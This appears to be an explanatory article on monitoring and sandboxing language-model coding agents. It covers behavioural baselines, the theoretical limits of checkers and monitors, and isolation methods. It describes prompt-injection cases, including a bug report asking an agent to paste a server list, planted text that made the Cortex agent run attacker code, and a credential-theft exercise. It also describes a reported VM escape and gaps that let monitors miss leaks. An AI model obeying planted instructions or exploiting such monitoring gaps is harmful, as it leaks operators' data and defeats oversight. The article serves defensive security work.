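# Security monitoring of language-model agents whose actions cannot be listed in advance

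## How ordinary services are monitored and how an agent differs

Runtime security monitoring means watching what running software does in order to catch or stop attacks. On company servers, it relies mostly on regularity. A program that does one job does much the same things every day, so defenders can record its normal behaviour and treat anything else as suspect. This is harder with a language-model agent, which is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. Companies now give such agents a command line and access to their code. Each step depends on text the agent has just read, so nobody can list in advance everything it may legitimately do.

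### Containers, microservices and system calls

Much of the software behind a modern website runs in containers. NIST, the US standards institute, describes containers in its *Application Container Security Guide* (SP 800-190, 2017) as a mix of operating-system virtualization and software packaging. The applications on one machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, but each has its own isolated view of the machine. Developers pack the files an application needs into an image, and a container is a running copy of that image.

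*NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017), the institute's short summary of the guide, describes the properties that make a container predictable. Developers often divide an application into microservices, components that each have a single well-defined function and run in their own container. The image should hold only the executables and libraries that the application requires. Instead of altering a running container, operators destroy it and start a new one from an updated image. An organisation can therefore deploy exactly the software and configuration that it tested.

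The summary offers this as general background on container security. O'Reilly's book chapter *Container Runtime Protection* explicitly applies the idea to monitoring. It explains that because every container from one image should behave the same way, defenders can define a profile of expected behaviour for the image and use it to police traffic to and from all of its containers.

Monitors can watch system calls as well as traffic. A system call is a request to the kernel, which a program must make to open a file or a network connection. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) chose to observe system calls in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* because code on a disk does little harm until it runs, and running programs do their damage through the kernel.

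Defenders can use what they observe to block an action before it happens, or to detect it, which means letting it go ahead and raising an alert. NIST's guidance for Linux containers includes a blocking measure. Chandramouli and colleagues report that each container should have a list of allowable system calls where the platform supports one, fitted to the type of application, and a list of prohibited calls, such as those that reboot the host. An allowlist is a list of what is permitted, with everything else refused. If it is wrong, a working service breaks at once. A wrong alert only wastes somebody's time, but a correct one may arrive after the data has left the system.

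*The Evolution of System-call Monitoring* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, 2008) describes an intermediate approach in pH, a Linux kernel extension that slowed suspicious programs down. The delay was imperceptible for an isolated unusual system call but grew exponentially when such calls clustered, so a real attack tended to stall for hours or days, while a false alarm usually went unnoticed.

The checkout service of a small online shop might make only three calls to other services: one to the catalogue to get a price, one to the payment service to charge a card, and one to a database to store the order. The shop's owner can list these calls in a few minutes and configure the network to block any others. If an attacker takes over the checkout service and tries to send card numbers to a machine abroad, the connection will fail, or at least stand out, even if the owner did not foresee that attack.

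### Learning normal behaviour from examples

Larger programs do too much for anyone to write down by hand, so defenders learn the profile from recordings. Such a profile of normal behaviour, learned or written, is a baseline. The 1996 experiments by Forrest and colleagues are an early and very simple case. They recorded the system calls of a program during normal use, slid a short window along the recording, and noted which calls followed which, and at what distance. Their worked example starts from eight calls:

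open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

(The call mmap maps a file into memory and getrlimit asks about resource limits, though the method makes no use of what the calls mean.) With a lookahead of three positions, the recording yields this database:

| Call | Next call | Two later | Three later |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
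| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | none |

Suppose a new recording is identical except that the fourth call is open instead of mmap. Four pairs fail to match the database; for instance, the database has no case of open directly following open. For a recording of length L and a lookahead of k, the maximum number of mismatches is k(L − (k + 1)/2), which is 18 here. The mismatch rate is therefore 4 out of 18, or 22 per cent.

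The researchers mainly tested sendmail, a Unix mail program with fairly varied behaviour. They wrote 112 messages to exercise as many of its normal functions as they could, and these produced over 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, the database held only about 1,500 entries, and almost no new ones appeared after roughly the first 3,000 calls. They estimated that the database covered about 0.00005 per cent of all possible patterns, although they note that sendmail could never have produced many of the others.

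Attacks showed up against this background, though sometimes faintly. With the longest window, eleven calls, an attack that overflowed a memory buffer in sendmail gave mismatch rates between 1.7 and 5.3 per cent across several variants. Another attack, which abused an old mail alias to overwrite files, gave only 0.3 per cent. A harmless fault, in which two accounts forwarded mail to each other in a loop, gave 2.3 per cent. The size of a deviation was therefore a poor guide to intent, and a person still had to investigate.

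These results provide less evidence about false positives, the harmless cases that a monitor flags by mistake. Forrest and colleagues added each mismatch from their own normal messages to the database, so those messages were bound to match eventually, and they had not yet tried the method on a mail server in daily use. The 2008 review by Forrest and colleagues partly fills this gap. At MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the profile of the printing program lpr grew quickly in production use and then settled at a nearly fixed size. However, the profile was very specific to that site, as only 29 per cent of its sequences also appeared in lpr's profile at the University of New Mexico.

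The 1996 paper by Forrest and colleagues gives two conditions for the method to work. First, the program's system calls must be locally consistent in normal operation, which is likely because most program code does not change and makes its calls at fixed places. Second, an attack must cause the program to make some unusual short sequence of calls. The method will almost certainly miss an attack that does not, such as an intruder logging in with somebody else's password. It also ignores the details of each call, so it registers that a program opened a file but not which file.

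Later attackers exploited both gaps. The 2008 review by Forrest and colleagues cites one attack that hid eight harmful calls among 128 that had no effect, so the whole sequence looked normal. Other attacks it cites kept the usual sequence of calls and changed only their details.

According to the review, anomaly detectors profiled human users before anyone profiled programs this way, and critics often faulted them for false alarms because people behave erratically. Server programs suited the technique because they repeat a limited set of tasks.

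### One turn of the agent loop

The online shop also uses a coding agent to fix bugs. The agent has a copy of the shop's code repository and a shell, which is a command line where it can run programs. It can download software from a package registry, and it can read and answer reports on a public issue tracker, where anyone may post. The repository contains a sensitive file, data/servers.csv, which lists the company's internal servers.

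Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix the bug described in a certain report. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, assembles the context, the text that the model will see. This includes standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the developer's request. The harness sends the context to the model, which returns a tool call, a structured request for the harness to do something, in this case to fetch the bug report. The model does not access the network or the disk itself. The harness carries out the request, adds the report to the context and calls the model again. The next tool call may be to search the code, and later ones to edit a file and run the tests, until the model returns a final answer. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the same process into eight stages, from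 the user's first message to the delivered reply, with a possible loop between the model and its tools. One pass from request to finish is a run, and the recorded sequence of actions and results is its trace.

The harness has to send everything again at each turn because the model keeps no record between calls. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, list this among the traits that separate language-model agents from conventional ones. Two other traits they list also affect monitoring. The same query can produce different answers because the model samples its output from a probability distribution, and small changes in wording can add up to large differences in the output. They note that adjusting the sampling to reduce this variation has had mixed results. Perrier and Bennett are mainly concerned with whether such systems should count as agents, but these traits also make it harder for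 a defender to establish a stable baseline.

The loop also exposes the agent to attack. The developer's request and the stranger's bug report reach the model as text in one context, with no firm barrier between instructions and data. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material the agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a product-review page contains a hidden instruction to call the payment tool, along with a claim that the user has authorised a tip to the page's creator. In another, an email search returns a message containing a claim that the search failed and an instruction to delete a project folder to clear the cache.

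### Two harmless repairs and an attack

The shop's agent might leave these two traces on an ordinary day. The left column shows it fixing a discount that rounds to the wrong cent, and the right column an internal status page that crashes on a blank row in the server list.

| Step | Rounding bug | Status-page bug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the report on the issue tracker | Reads the report on the issue tracker |
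| 2 | Searches the code for the rounding function | Runs the status page to reproduce the crash |
| 3 | Edits one line | Opens data/servers.csv to find the blank row |
| 4 | Runs the tests | Downloads a file-parsing package from the registry |
| 5 | Posts a comment that the bug is fixed | Writes a short script and runs it on the file |
| 6 | | Edits two files and runs the tests |
| 7 | | Posts a comment that the bug is fixed |

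Both runs were harmless and did what the developer asked. A monitor with a baseline built from repairs like the first would flag most of the second, including the sensitive file, the download and a program that did not exist a minute earlier. The agent might take different steps even if it fixed the same rounding bug again. Any one of the flagged events would be alarming in the checkout service, but reading files, running programs and opening connections are part of the agent's normal work.

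Suppose a stranger posts a bug report asking the agent to paste the contents of data/servers.csv into its reply so that others can reproduce the problem. If the agent complies, it reads the report, opens the file and posts a comment. This trace is shorter than that of the status-page repair, and each kind of action in it also occurs there. The harm is that the agent disclosed the file's contents at a stranger's request, but a list of system calls shows neither what the comment contains nor whose request the agent followed.

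*Agentic AI Tooling* (Magallon, 2026) describes a July 2025 demonstration in which researchers at the firm General Analysis planted instructions in a support ticket. A coding agent with broad database privileges then read private tables and sent access tokens back through the same support channel.

Neither of the two conditions from 1996 holds well for an agent. The harness is static code and would probably pass the test of local consistency, but the variety comes from the programs the agent starts through the shell, and ordinary programs differ a great deal. Forrest and colleagues compared the file-listing command ls, in its detailed form, with the sendmail database. At a window of six, 32 per cent of the sequences from ls were abnormal, while no attack on sendmail exceeded 4.2 per cent. An agent that only lists a directory would therefore look several times more abnormal than a break-in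 when compared with a baseline built for a single program.

Keeping a separate baseline for each program, as Forrest and colleagues did, would not solve the problem, because every program in the attack on the shop behaves as intended. Nobody has injected machine code or forced an error, so no program need run an unusual sequence, and the condition that attacks disturb the pattern fails as well. A very broad baseline that admits everything the agent has ever done would not help either. In the limiting case, described in the 1996 paper, every possible sequence counts as normal and the monitor can never detect an anomaly.

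### The vendors' claim

At least one container-security company, Sysdig, now tells its customers much the same. Writing for the company, Magallon states that "traditional behavioral baselines do not work for AI agents" because the same agent takes different steps each time it gets the same task, and because the actions a defender would want to detect are its normal behaviour. Sysdig sells runtime security, and the article ends by presenting its product for AI workloads and inviting readers to request a demonstration, so the claim about baselines supports a sales pitch. Magallon admits that most runtime security products, including Sysdig's, have relied on baselines, but he offers no measurements.

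The claim is still plausible, because erratic human users were hard to profile long before the product existed, and an agent with a shell is more like a human user than like a mail server. But Magallon overstates the contrast when he writes that a web server always makes the same system calls, since the two lpr profiles differed so much. His argument also concerns only the profiles that container products use. Experiments would have to show whether a profile learned from an agent's own tool calls would do better.

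He proposes confining the agent tightly instead of using baselines, and treating violations of the sandbox, the enforced boundary around the agent, as the anomalies. He would also log the agent's tool calls and write rules against actions that are always suspicious. His sample rule, which he calls illustrative, raises an alert when an agent's container opens a file in the usual directories for cloud and login keys, a file whose name ends in .env, or a file whose path contains "credentials". The shop's data/servers.csv matches none of these patterns. Its owner could add the file to the rule by name, but the status-page repair would then trigger a critical alert too.

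## Which parts of an agent's behaviour can be listed in advance

Computer scientists often describe a system as a set of states and a set of transitions, the steps that take it from one state to another. We can use this description to compare what the owner could write down about the shop's checkout service and about its coding agent before each one runs.

### The checkout service and the agent as transition systems

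The checkout service needs only three states: it is waiting for a customer, it has a price, or it has charged the card. The diagram below shows the service as an automaton, with an arrow for each permitted step.

```
            ask for price            charge card
[waiting] ----------------> [priced] -----------> [charged]
    ^                        |    ^                   |
    |                        +----+                   |
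    |                     ask for price               |
    +-------------------------------------------------+
                       store order
```

The small loop in the diagram covers customers who change their basket before paying. Three states and three calls make nine combinations, of which the diagram permits four. A network allowlist would permit the three calls in any order, but a monitor that follows the diagram would stop the service from charging a card before it had a price or storing an order that nobody had paid for. The owner only has to write down the four arrows, although they permit 1,873 different sequences of twenty calls from the waiting state.

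If an agent takes twenty steps and can choose any of ten tools at each step, there are 10^20 possible sequences of tools. A program that examined a million sequences per second would need about three million years to examine them all. This count ignores the arguments of each tool call, such as a file name or the text of a message. If every tool accepted just 100 different arguments, the total would be 10^60. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a theoretical study of guardrails for agents, defines an action as a type together with its data. Under this definition, even a short list of tools gives infinitely many actions if the data can take infinitely many values.

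The main difficulty in listing an agent's behaviour in advance is finding a manageable diagram that separates legitimate runs from harmful ones. The number of possible sequences does not decide whether this can be done, since even the four arrows of the checkout service cover infinitely many sequences if there is no limit on length. A diagram with one state and ten arrows leading back to it would cover everything the agent might do, including harmful steps. For the checkout service, the current state is enough to decide whether the next call is proper. Whether the agent may post a certain comment depends on what the developer asked for, what the agent has read and what the comment contains. A state that captured all of this would have to include the whole context and the files in the sandbox, and it would rarely recur.

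This is also a practical problem for model checking, which explores the states a system can reach and tests whether any breaks a rule. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and enforcing agent safety, reports that the number of states explodes at realistic task sizes.

### Why a shell command is itself a program

Most of the variety in the agent's actions comes from one of its ten tools, the shell. Shell commands can contain variables, conditions and loops, and they can start other programs, so allowing an agent to run them gives it a programming language.

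*CARE* (2026) presents a checker for commands that agents propose. In one example, a command stores the name of the deletion program, its options and the path of the system logs in three variables, then joins them and runs the result. The checker reassembles the pieces and blocks the deletion. It cannot settle some commands this way, such as one that copies a finished build to another machine, so it passes them to a language model to evaluate. Parsers for different shell dialects also grouped the arguments of some commands differently.

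In that example, all the pieces were present in the text. When the shop's agent runs the tests, however, the command may be only two words long, and its effects depend on test files that the agent may have edited a minute earlier. Installing a package can also run a script someone else wrote. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and judges the observed effects.

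Even if a checker could read all of the code involved, Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, would limit what it could predict. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it will ever upload the server list, although it is easy to check whether a program's text contains the word "servers".

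No checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is harmless. For any program Q, one can write a new program that runs Q in a sandbox and then uploads data/servers.csv. The new program is harmless exactly when Q never finishes. A checker that was always right could therefore tell whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that nobody knows to be safe or unsafe. It searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the program will search forever, but the conjecture is unproved, and certifying the program as safe would amount to proving it. Pérez-Acle tested the program by running it for up to a million steps, and it passed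 every test.

He also shows that running a program for long enough will confirm that it performs a forbidden action, if it ever does, but a thousand steps without one do not prove that the next step will be harmless. Therefore, no rulebook can admit all the safe programs and no unsafe ones if each entry must rest on evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

*Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that no analysis can decide, for arbitrary programs, properties such as "This agent stays within its refund limit". *The Two Boundaries* (2026) applies the theorem to any framework that gives an agent unrestricted use of a general-purpose language and then tries to govern it by analysing its programs. Both are right about prediction, but this implies little for monitoring. Software outside the agent can enforce the refund limit without predicting what the agent will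 do, by adding up the refunds as the agent requests them and refusing any that would exceed the limit.

The theorem also concerns the worst case, with no limit on time or memory. Pérez-Acle proves that a time limit makes every such question decidable, but a checker that is always right must run for nearly the whole limit on some programs, so it is little faster than running them. In his simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the obstruction arose from programs built to defeat the checker and was not typical of ordinary ones. This is only partly reassuring for the shop, since a stranger who can inject instructions may also supply the program.

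A checker that makes mistakes can still be useful if they are in a known direction, for example if it refuses any command it cannot fully resolve. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) recommends writing undecidable policies on the assumption that whatever enforces them will make errors.

### What a monitor can enforce by watching one run

A monitor that watches a program run does not have to predict its behaviour, but it has limits of its own. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied mechanisms that observe the steps of an execution and stop it when the next step would break a policy. Firewalls belong to this class, as do most of the access controls in operating systems. He proved that such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties. In this technical sense, a safety property states that some definite bad thing never happens. The policy must meet three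 conditions:

- It judges each execution on its own, without comparing it with other executions.
- Once an execution has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

These conditions follow from the fact that the monitor observes only one execution and must act at a definite moment, based on the steps so far. They are necessary but not sufficient, since Schneider also found safety properties that no such monitor can enforce. One example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource, because stopping the program does not stop time from passing.

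"Enforceable Security Policies" (Schneider, 2000) includes the example of a policy that forbids sending messages after reading a file. Its automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read". The program may do anything in the first state, but reading a file moves it to the second, which has no transition for sending.

The shop's owner could adopt this rule for data/servers.csv, and a monitor could enforce it. It would stop the attack from the bug report and allow the rounding repair. But the status-page repair downloads a package after opening the file. Because a download request can carry data out, the monitor should count it as sending, so the rule would also block this useful repair.

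Schneider points out that a monitor that cannot enforce a policy exactly can enforce a stricter one, but it will then stop some harmless executions. The strictest such policy forbids everything. He also warns that a rule against sending messages works only if its author has identified every way to send one, which is hard when an agent can write its own network client in the shell.

The theorem excludes duties with no deadline. Schneider's example is a guarantee that a seller provides a service the customer has paid for. The seller may still deliver at any moment, so no finite record can prove a violation. Ray adapts the result to software that must approve or block an agent's tool call before it takes effect. Such a gate can enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, or a ban on sending anything after the user has revoked access. It cannot enforce a rule that a confirmation must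 eventually follow every payment. A more powerful monitor could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, but the gate cannot retract an irreversible payment it has already approved. Similarly, the shop can stop its agent from closing a bug report before the tests have passed, but blocking actions cannot make the agent answer every report.

Excluding information flow matters more for the shop. Whether secret information influenced a message depends partly on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and a single execution does not show this. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a scheduling assistant that may disclose when its user is free, but not why she is busy. The assistant is run twice with the same inputs, except that one busy slot is an ordinary meeting in the first run and a confidential interview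 in the second. If it proposes different free slots in the two runs, the confidential reason has influenced its message, even though each proposal looks normal.

They define the requirement as follows, for any two runs t and t′:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Here low is the declared purpose and other non-sensitive input, hi is the sensitive context, and D selects the part of that context that the agent may use for that purpose. The function obs gives what the agent discloses, and α keeps only the details that matter to the policy. Two runs that agree on all the permitted input must also agree on what they disclose.

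Monitoring one run at a time cannot reliably enforce a requirement that runs agree with each other. Any run agrees with itself, so it satisfies the requirement when taken alone, and a monitor that never raises a false alarm will miss every violation. The alternative is to accept false alarms, for instance by blocking all messages once the agent has read something confidential. Comparing runs helps, but a language model's output varies by chance, so one different answer proves little and a defender needs many samples.

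Pandey and colleagues also tested nine language models as monitors, using a constructed violation spread across two runs. The models approved nearly every action when shown the actions separately, but flagged the violation when shown both runs together. None of the six guardrails the researchers surveyed compares runs. The test shows what such monitors can miss, but not how often agents leak information this way. In an offline audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every class of failure the researchers tested.

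Schneider's theorem also does not cover how a monitor recognises the bad thing. Keeping a running total of transfers takes only simple arithmetic. Ray contrasts this with a rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients, which requires a judgement about meaning that only a fallible classifier can make. In the shop, a monitor could easily spot a verbatim copy of the server list in a comment but could miss a summary in the agent's own words.

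### How many written rules are ready to enforce

Developers already write many rules for coding agents, usually in plain English, in instruction files named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the harness gives to the model. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, collected 84 of these files from 64 popular public repositories in May 2026 to find out what software would need in order to enforce the rules. They extracted 2,116 statements. About 64 per cent were policies, meaning they required, forbade or attached conditions to some action. The rest were descriptions, such as which programming language the project uses.

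Of the 1,361 policies, 17 per cent concerned only the agent's reasoning or style of communication. The other 83 per cent were system-observable, meaning that software could in principle check them against file contents, commands or network connections. The researchers then asked what information an enforcement tool would need beyond the wording of each observable policy.

| Context needed | Share of 1,127 observable policies | Example from the files |
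|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | "Never push to main directly." |
| The project | 64.2% | "Run the full test suite before committing." |
| The current task | 9.4% | "Do not update dependencies without approval." |

Of these policies, 73.6 per cent needed project or task context before they could become rules. A tool cannot enforce the example about tests until someone specifies which command runs the full test suite. Policies that relate several events, such as running the tests and then committing, made up 16 per cent of all policies, and 95 per cent of them depended on context.

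Zheng and colleagues conclude that a fixed set of rules can cover only the self-contained policies. This is true for a vendor who ships the same rules to every customer, and it supports their design, in which the agent writes the concrete rules and the operating system enforces them. But the shop has one repository, and its owner knows which command runs the tests. For a single deployment, most project context is available before the agent starts. If the owner could supply all of it, fixed rules would fail to cover only the 9.4 per cent of policies that depend on the task. That share may be somewhat higher, because the study gave each policy a single label and some may need both project and task context.

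The survey also has limits as evidence about security. The files mostly contain working conventions, so the figures describe the rules developers write for agents better than the rules a security team would want. The sample favoured recent AI-agent projects. Language models extracted and labelled the statements, and human annotators checked a sample of 100.

### How predictable the next step is

An agent's behaviour might be fairly regular in practice even if the list of possible action sequences is extremely long. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026), a technical report from Rival Research on a system for analysing agent logs, measures this. Four agents, each with a different language model, reviewed the same 2,737 warnings from code-security scanners and had to decide whether each warning was a real problem. They had at most twenty steps per warning, in which they could read files, search the code, look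 up symbols and consult a tool of known vulnerability patterns. This produced 10,515 runs with 87,140 steps in total.

Dar sorted the steps into 29 behaviours by matching patterns in their text. Reading the flagged code was one behaviour, for example, and looking for protections around it was another. He then measured how uncertain the next behaviour was, in bits, using the standard measure, entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible behaviour. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and n equally likely options have an entropy of log₂ n.

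If all 29 behaviours were equally likely, the uncertainty about the agent's next behaviour would be about 4.9 bits. Some behaviours are more common than others, so on the runs Dar held back for testing it was about 4.2 bits, equivalent to about 18 equally likely options (2^4.2). Knowing the agent's current behaviour reduced it to about 3.3 bits, or about 10 options (2^3.3). Knowing the previous behaviour as well removed at most another 0.02 bits.

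Ten is an average, not a limit on how many behaviours can follow. It is still a lot for such a narrow task, in which the agents could only read and search. The runs averaged about eight steps, and ten options at each step would give around 10^8 sequences, some ten thousand times the number of runs recorded. Even a large log will therefore contain only a small part of the reasonably likely sequences. Training a model on the log to learn which behaviours tend to follow each other is one way to look for suspicious runs, but an unusual step would be weak evidence of an attack.

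The figure also depends heavily on the setting. Using fewer, broader categories would lower the uncertainty, and including file names or message text would raise it. A coding agent that can also edit files and run programs would probably be less predictable than these four, though Dar did not test one. He predicted each behaviour only from earlier ones, so a monitor that also used the task and the agent's latest tool result might predict more accurately.

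Another of Dar's results suggests that an agent's behaviour depends heavily on its task. He compared how often each behaviour occurred in different runs, using a similarity score that is 1 when the proportions are identical. Runs by two models reviewing the same warning scored 0.58, while runs by one model reviewing two warnings scored 0.29, barely more than the 0.23 for unrelated runs. A profile of an agent's behaviour on one kind of task should therefore be more informative than a single profile covering all its tasks.

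### Browsers, build servers and human users

Before language-model agents existed, companies had to some degree secured other software, and their employees' use of computers, without listing the behaviour in advance. A web browser runs scripts from whatever site its user visits. A build server, which compiles and tests a company's software, runs whatever code the developers submit. A shell accepts any command, and nobody has ever had a complete list of what an employee may legitimately do at a computer.

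The objection is largely correct. Schneider's theory assumed that a monitor has no information about a program's future steps, and one of his motivating cases was mobile code, such as Java programs that arrive over a network. His automaton for reading and sending would work the same way whether a person, a script or a language model chose the steps. Being unable to list an agent's behaviour therefore does not prevent monitoring. Containers that behave regularly are the special case, and defenders who relied on that regularity are losing an advantage they never had with browsers or people.

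A browser, however, can identify which site a script came from and give it access only to that site's data. The shop's agent reads the developer's request and the stranger's bug report in one context, so the harness cannot simply give the stranger's part of a decision less authority. Build servers can have a similar weakness if they run an outsider's code while holding the company's passwords, but their owner can at least run that code separately, without any passwords.

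Human employees are the closest comparison, since they also read messages from strangers while holding real authority, and some fall for fraudulent emails. Profiles of human users had a reputation for false alarms, which gives little reason to expect baselines to work well for agents. Employers rely more on limiting what each person can access, requiring a second person to approve certain actions, and keeping records. These measures should largely carry over to agents. An agent can act faster than a person, and one planted text might mislead many copies of it at once. But the harness can record everything the agent reads and every tool call it makes, which no employer could do for an employee.

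### What the owner can still list

The same approach works for the shop. Its owner cannot list the agent's legitimate sequences of steps, but can list what the agent may access or change and which results are unacceptable.

| What to list | Example for the shop's agent | What the list leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | The copy of the repository and a temporary folder | Which of these files a particular repair needs |
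| Destinations | The package registry and the issue tracker | What the agent sends there |
| Credentials | A key that can read bug reports and post comments | Whether a particular comment is appropriate |
| Forbidden effects | Changing the main branch or the deployment settings | Harm through effects that are permitted |
| Forbidden flows | Contents of data/servers.csv reaching the issue tracker | Whether reworded text reveals the contents |

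These lists can be short because they describe the shop's systems, which its owner knows, rather than the many ways an agent might use them. If the sandbox permits connections only to the registry and the issue tracker, that limit applies to any program the agent later writes as well as to standard download programs. The effects of commands can be listed too. Sistla and colleagues reduce them to eleven kinds, including reading, copying, deleting and uploading.

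The owner also does not have to classify every possible program correctly. Pérez-Acle points out that a gatekeeper only needs a checkable set that contains everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. It may leave out programs that would be safe but that the shop can do without. If every repair can be done with a few well-understood commands and network access to two places, the owner may refuse everything else without trying to work out what it would do.

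The attack through the bug report uses only permitted resources, destinations and credentials, and it causes no forbidden effect, since posting comments is part of the agent's job. It breaks only the rule against the forbidden flow, so that rule matters most for this agent. The owner can write the rule in one line, but a monitor watching a single run cannot enforce it exactly. The owner must either block more than necessary, as the rule against sending after reading does, or rely on a fallible check of what each comment contains.

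## Building the sandbox

The shop's owner can use a sandbox to enforce the list of permitted files and destinations on every program the agent starts.

Having the harness check each command before running it is not enough. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, explains that once a command starts another program, the harness can neither see nor control what that program does, so attackers run a forbidden tool through a permitted one. Willison (2026) describes a case in Snowflake's Cortex agent, where text hidden in a code repository led the agent to run a command beginning with cat, a program that prints files. Cortex treated cat as safe to run without approval, but the rest of the line downloaded and ran the attacker's code. Restrictions in the operating system would have applied to that code too.

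The NVIDIA team considers three controls mandatory:

- Block network connections except to known destinations.
- Block writing to files outside the workspace, the folder in which the agent does its job.
- Block changes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are.

It only recommends giving the sandbox its own kernel. This ranking makes sense for an attack through planted text, which usually needs a way to send data out or leave something behind, and does not need a kernel flaw. But if code does break out of the sandbox, the limits on files and network may fail too.

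### Isolation strength

Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide from the company that develops the Claude models, compares four ways of isolating an agent.

| Method | What separates the code from the machine | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | Rules in the kernel about what a program may read, write or contact | Very low | A flaw in the shared kernel |
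| Container | A separate view of files, processes and network | Low, but more to configure | The same flaw, or careless settings |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | A layer that handles most system calls itself | Low for computation, high for heavy file use | A flaw in the layer |
| Virtual machine (VM) | A separate kernel, with support from the processor | Higher | A flaw in the software that runs the VM |

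Process restrictions are the easiest to adopt. Anthropic added them to Claude Code, its coding agent. The company's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users then saw 84 per cent fewer permission requests, because the agent could work freely inside the boundary. However, code under process restrictions or in a container still makes its system calls directly to the kernel that runs the whole machine.

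gVisor intercepts those calls before they reach the real kernel. According to Anthropic's deployment guide, this adds almost nothing to pure computation, makes simple system calls about twice as slow, and can make work that constantly opens and closes files 10 to 200 times slower. Suppose the shop's tests take a minute, of which 50 seconds are computation and ten are opening and closing files. At the lower figure they would take two and a half minutes, and at the upper figure about 34 minutes. The owner should therefore time the tests before choosing gVisor.

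A VM runs its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel does not directly expose the host machine. Firecracker can start a very small VM, called a microVM, in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. Anthropic warns that a VM is not automatically safer than gVisor, because a VM's security depends on the hypervisor (the program that runs the VM) and on the code that imitates devices such as disks and screens.

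Tests with recent models support this warning. Bruce Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) quotes an August 2026 article by the security firm Trail of Bits, whose tester had suspected that the model GPT 5.6-Cyber would escape from a VM. How often it escaped, and how, removed all doubt, and the tester concluded that an off-the-shelf VM cannot contain an agent skilled at hacking. Even a virtual display gives such an agent more code to attack. These findings are reasons to remove unneeded devices from the VM, as Firecracker does, and to expect that any single boundary may fail.

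The owner must also decide whether the harness runs inside the VM. Anthropic's engineers first put all of Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, inside a VM, but whenever the VM failed to start, the product could not respond to the user. They moved the agent loop outside and left only code execution inside. A harness that runs outside the VM should not be able to run commands outside it. In Claude Code's local sandbox, for example, a privileged process decides for each command whether to enforce the restrictions, and a persuasive planted instruction or a tired user can get it to make an exception.

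Strong isolation also makes an agent harder to monitor. Companies that tried Cowork found that the security software on their employees' computers detected the VM as a single process and could not inspect the activity inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Readable and writable files

The ban on writing outside the workspace matters because computers automatically run some files outside it. For example, a shell runs its startup file whenever the user opens a command line, so an agent that can edit this file can run code later, outside the sandbox. The agent could also replace a common program such as Python with a malicious copy, or change a download tool's settings so that it sends data to an attacker.

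This ban causes the shop little trouble because its agent works on a copy of the repository, but the agent could still delete or sabotage anything in that copy. Anthropic describes one remedy, an overlay that stores the agent's changes in a separate layer so that a person can inspect them and apply or discard them. Cowork also has a mode that lets the agent edit files but not delete them. In either case, the software must follow any symbolic links (files that point to other files) before it checks whether the agent may use a path. Otherwise, a link inside the workspace can lead to a file outside it.

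Reading is harder to limit because code folders often contain secrets. Anthropic warns that even read-only access can expose passwords in .env files, private keys and access tokens for package registries, and suggests copying only the source files the agent needs.

In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. The prompt included a step to read the employee's cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, the agent completed the theft 24 times. That rate comes from one carefully written prompt, so it does not apply to attacks in general. Because the instruction came from the agent's own user, a detector of planted text had nothing unusual to find. Keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach or blocking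 the outgoing connection would have stopped the theft without any judgement about intent.

The shop's owner could also leave data/servers.csv out of the workspace. This would stop the attack through the bug report, but the agent could no longer repair the status page. A sample file with invented servers would be enough if someone already knew that a blank row caused the crash, but finding the cause is part of the repair. So suppose the owner keeps the real file and makes it read-only.

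### Protected configuration files

Some of the most dangerous files are inside the workspace, including instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and the settings for hooks, which are commands the harness runs automatically at certain moments. If an agent edits these files, text planted in one run can control the next. The NVIDIA team points out that hooks often run outside the sandbox, and that a malicious hook in a repository can affect everyone who copies the repository.

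The team therefore wants people to edit the configuration file directly, with no approval button for such changes. This is somewhat less convenient, because the agent can no longer update its own instructions when the project changes.

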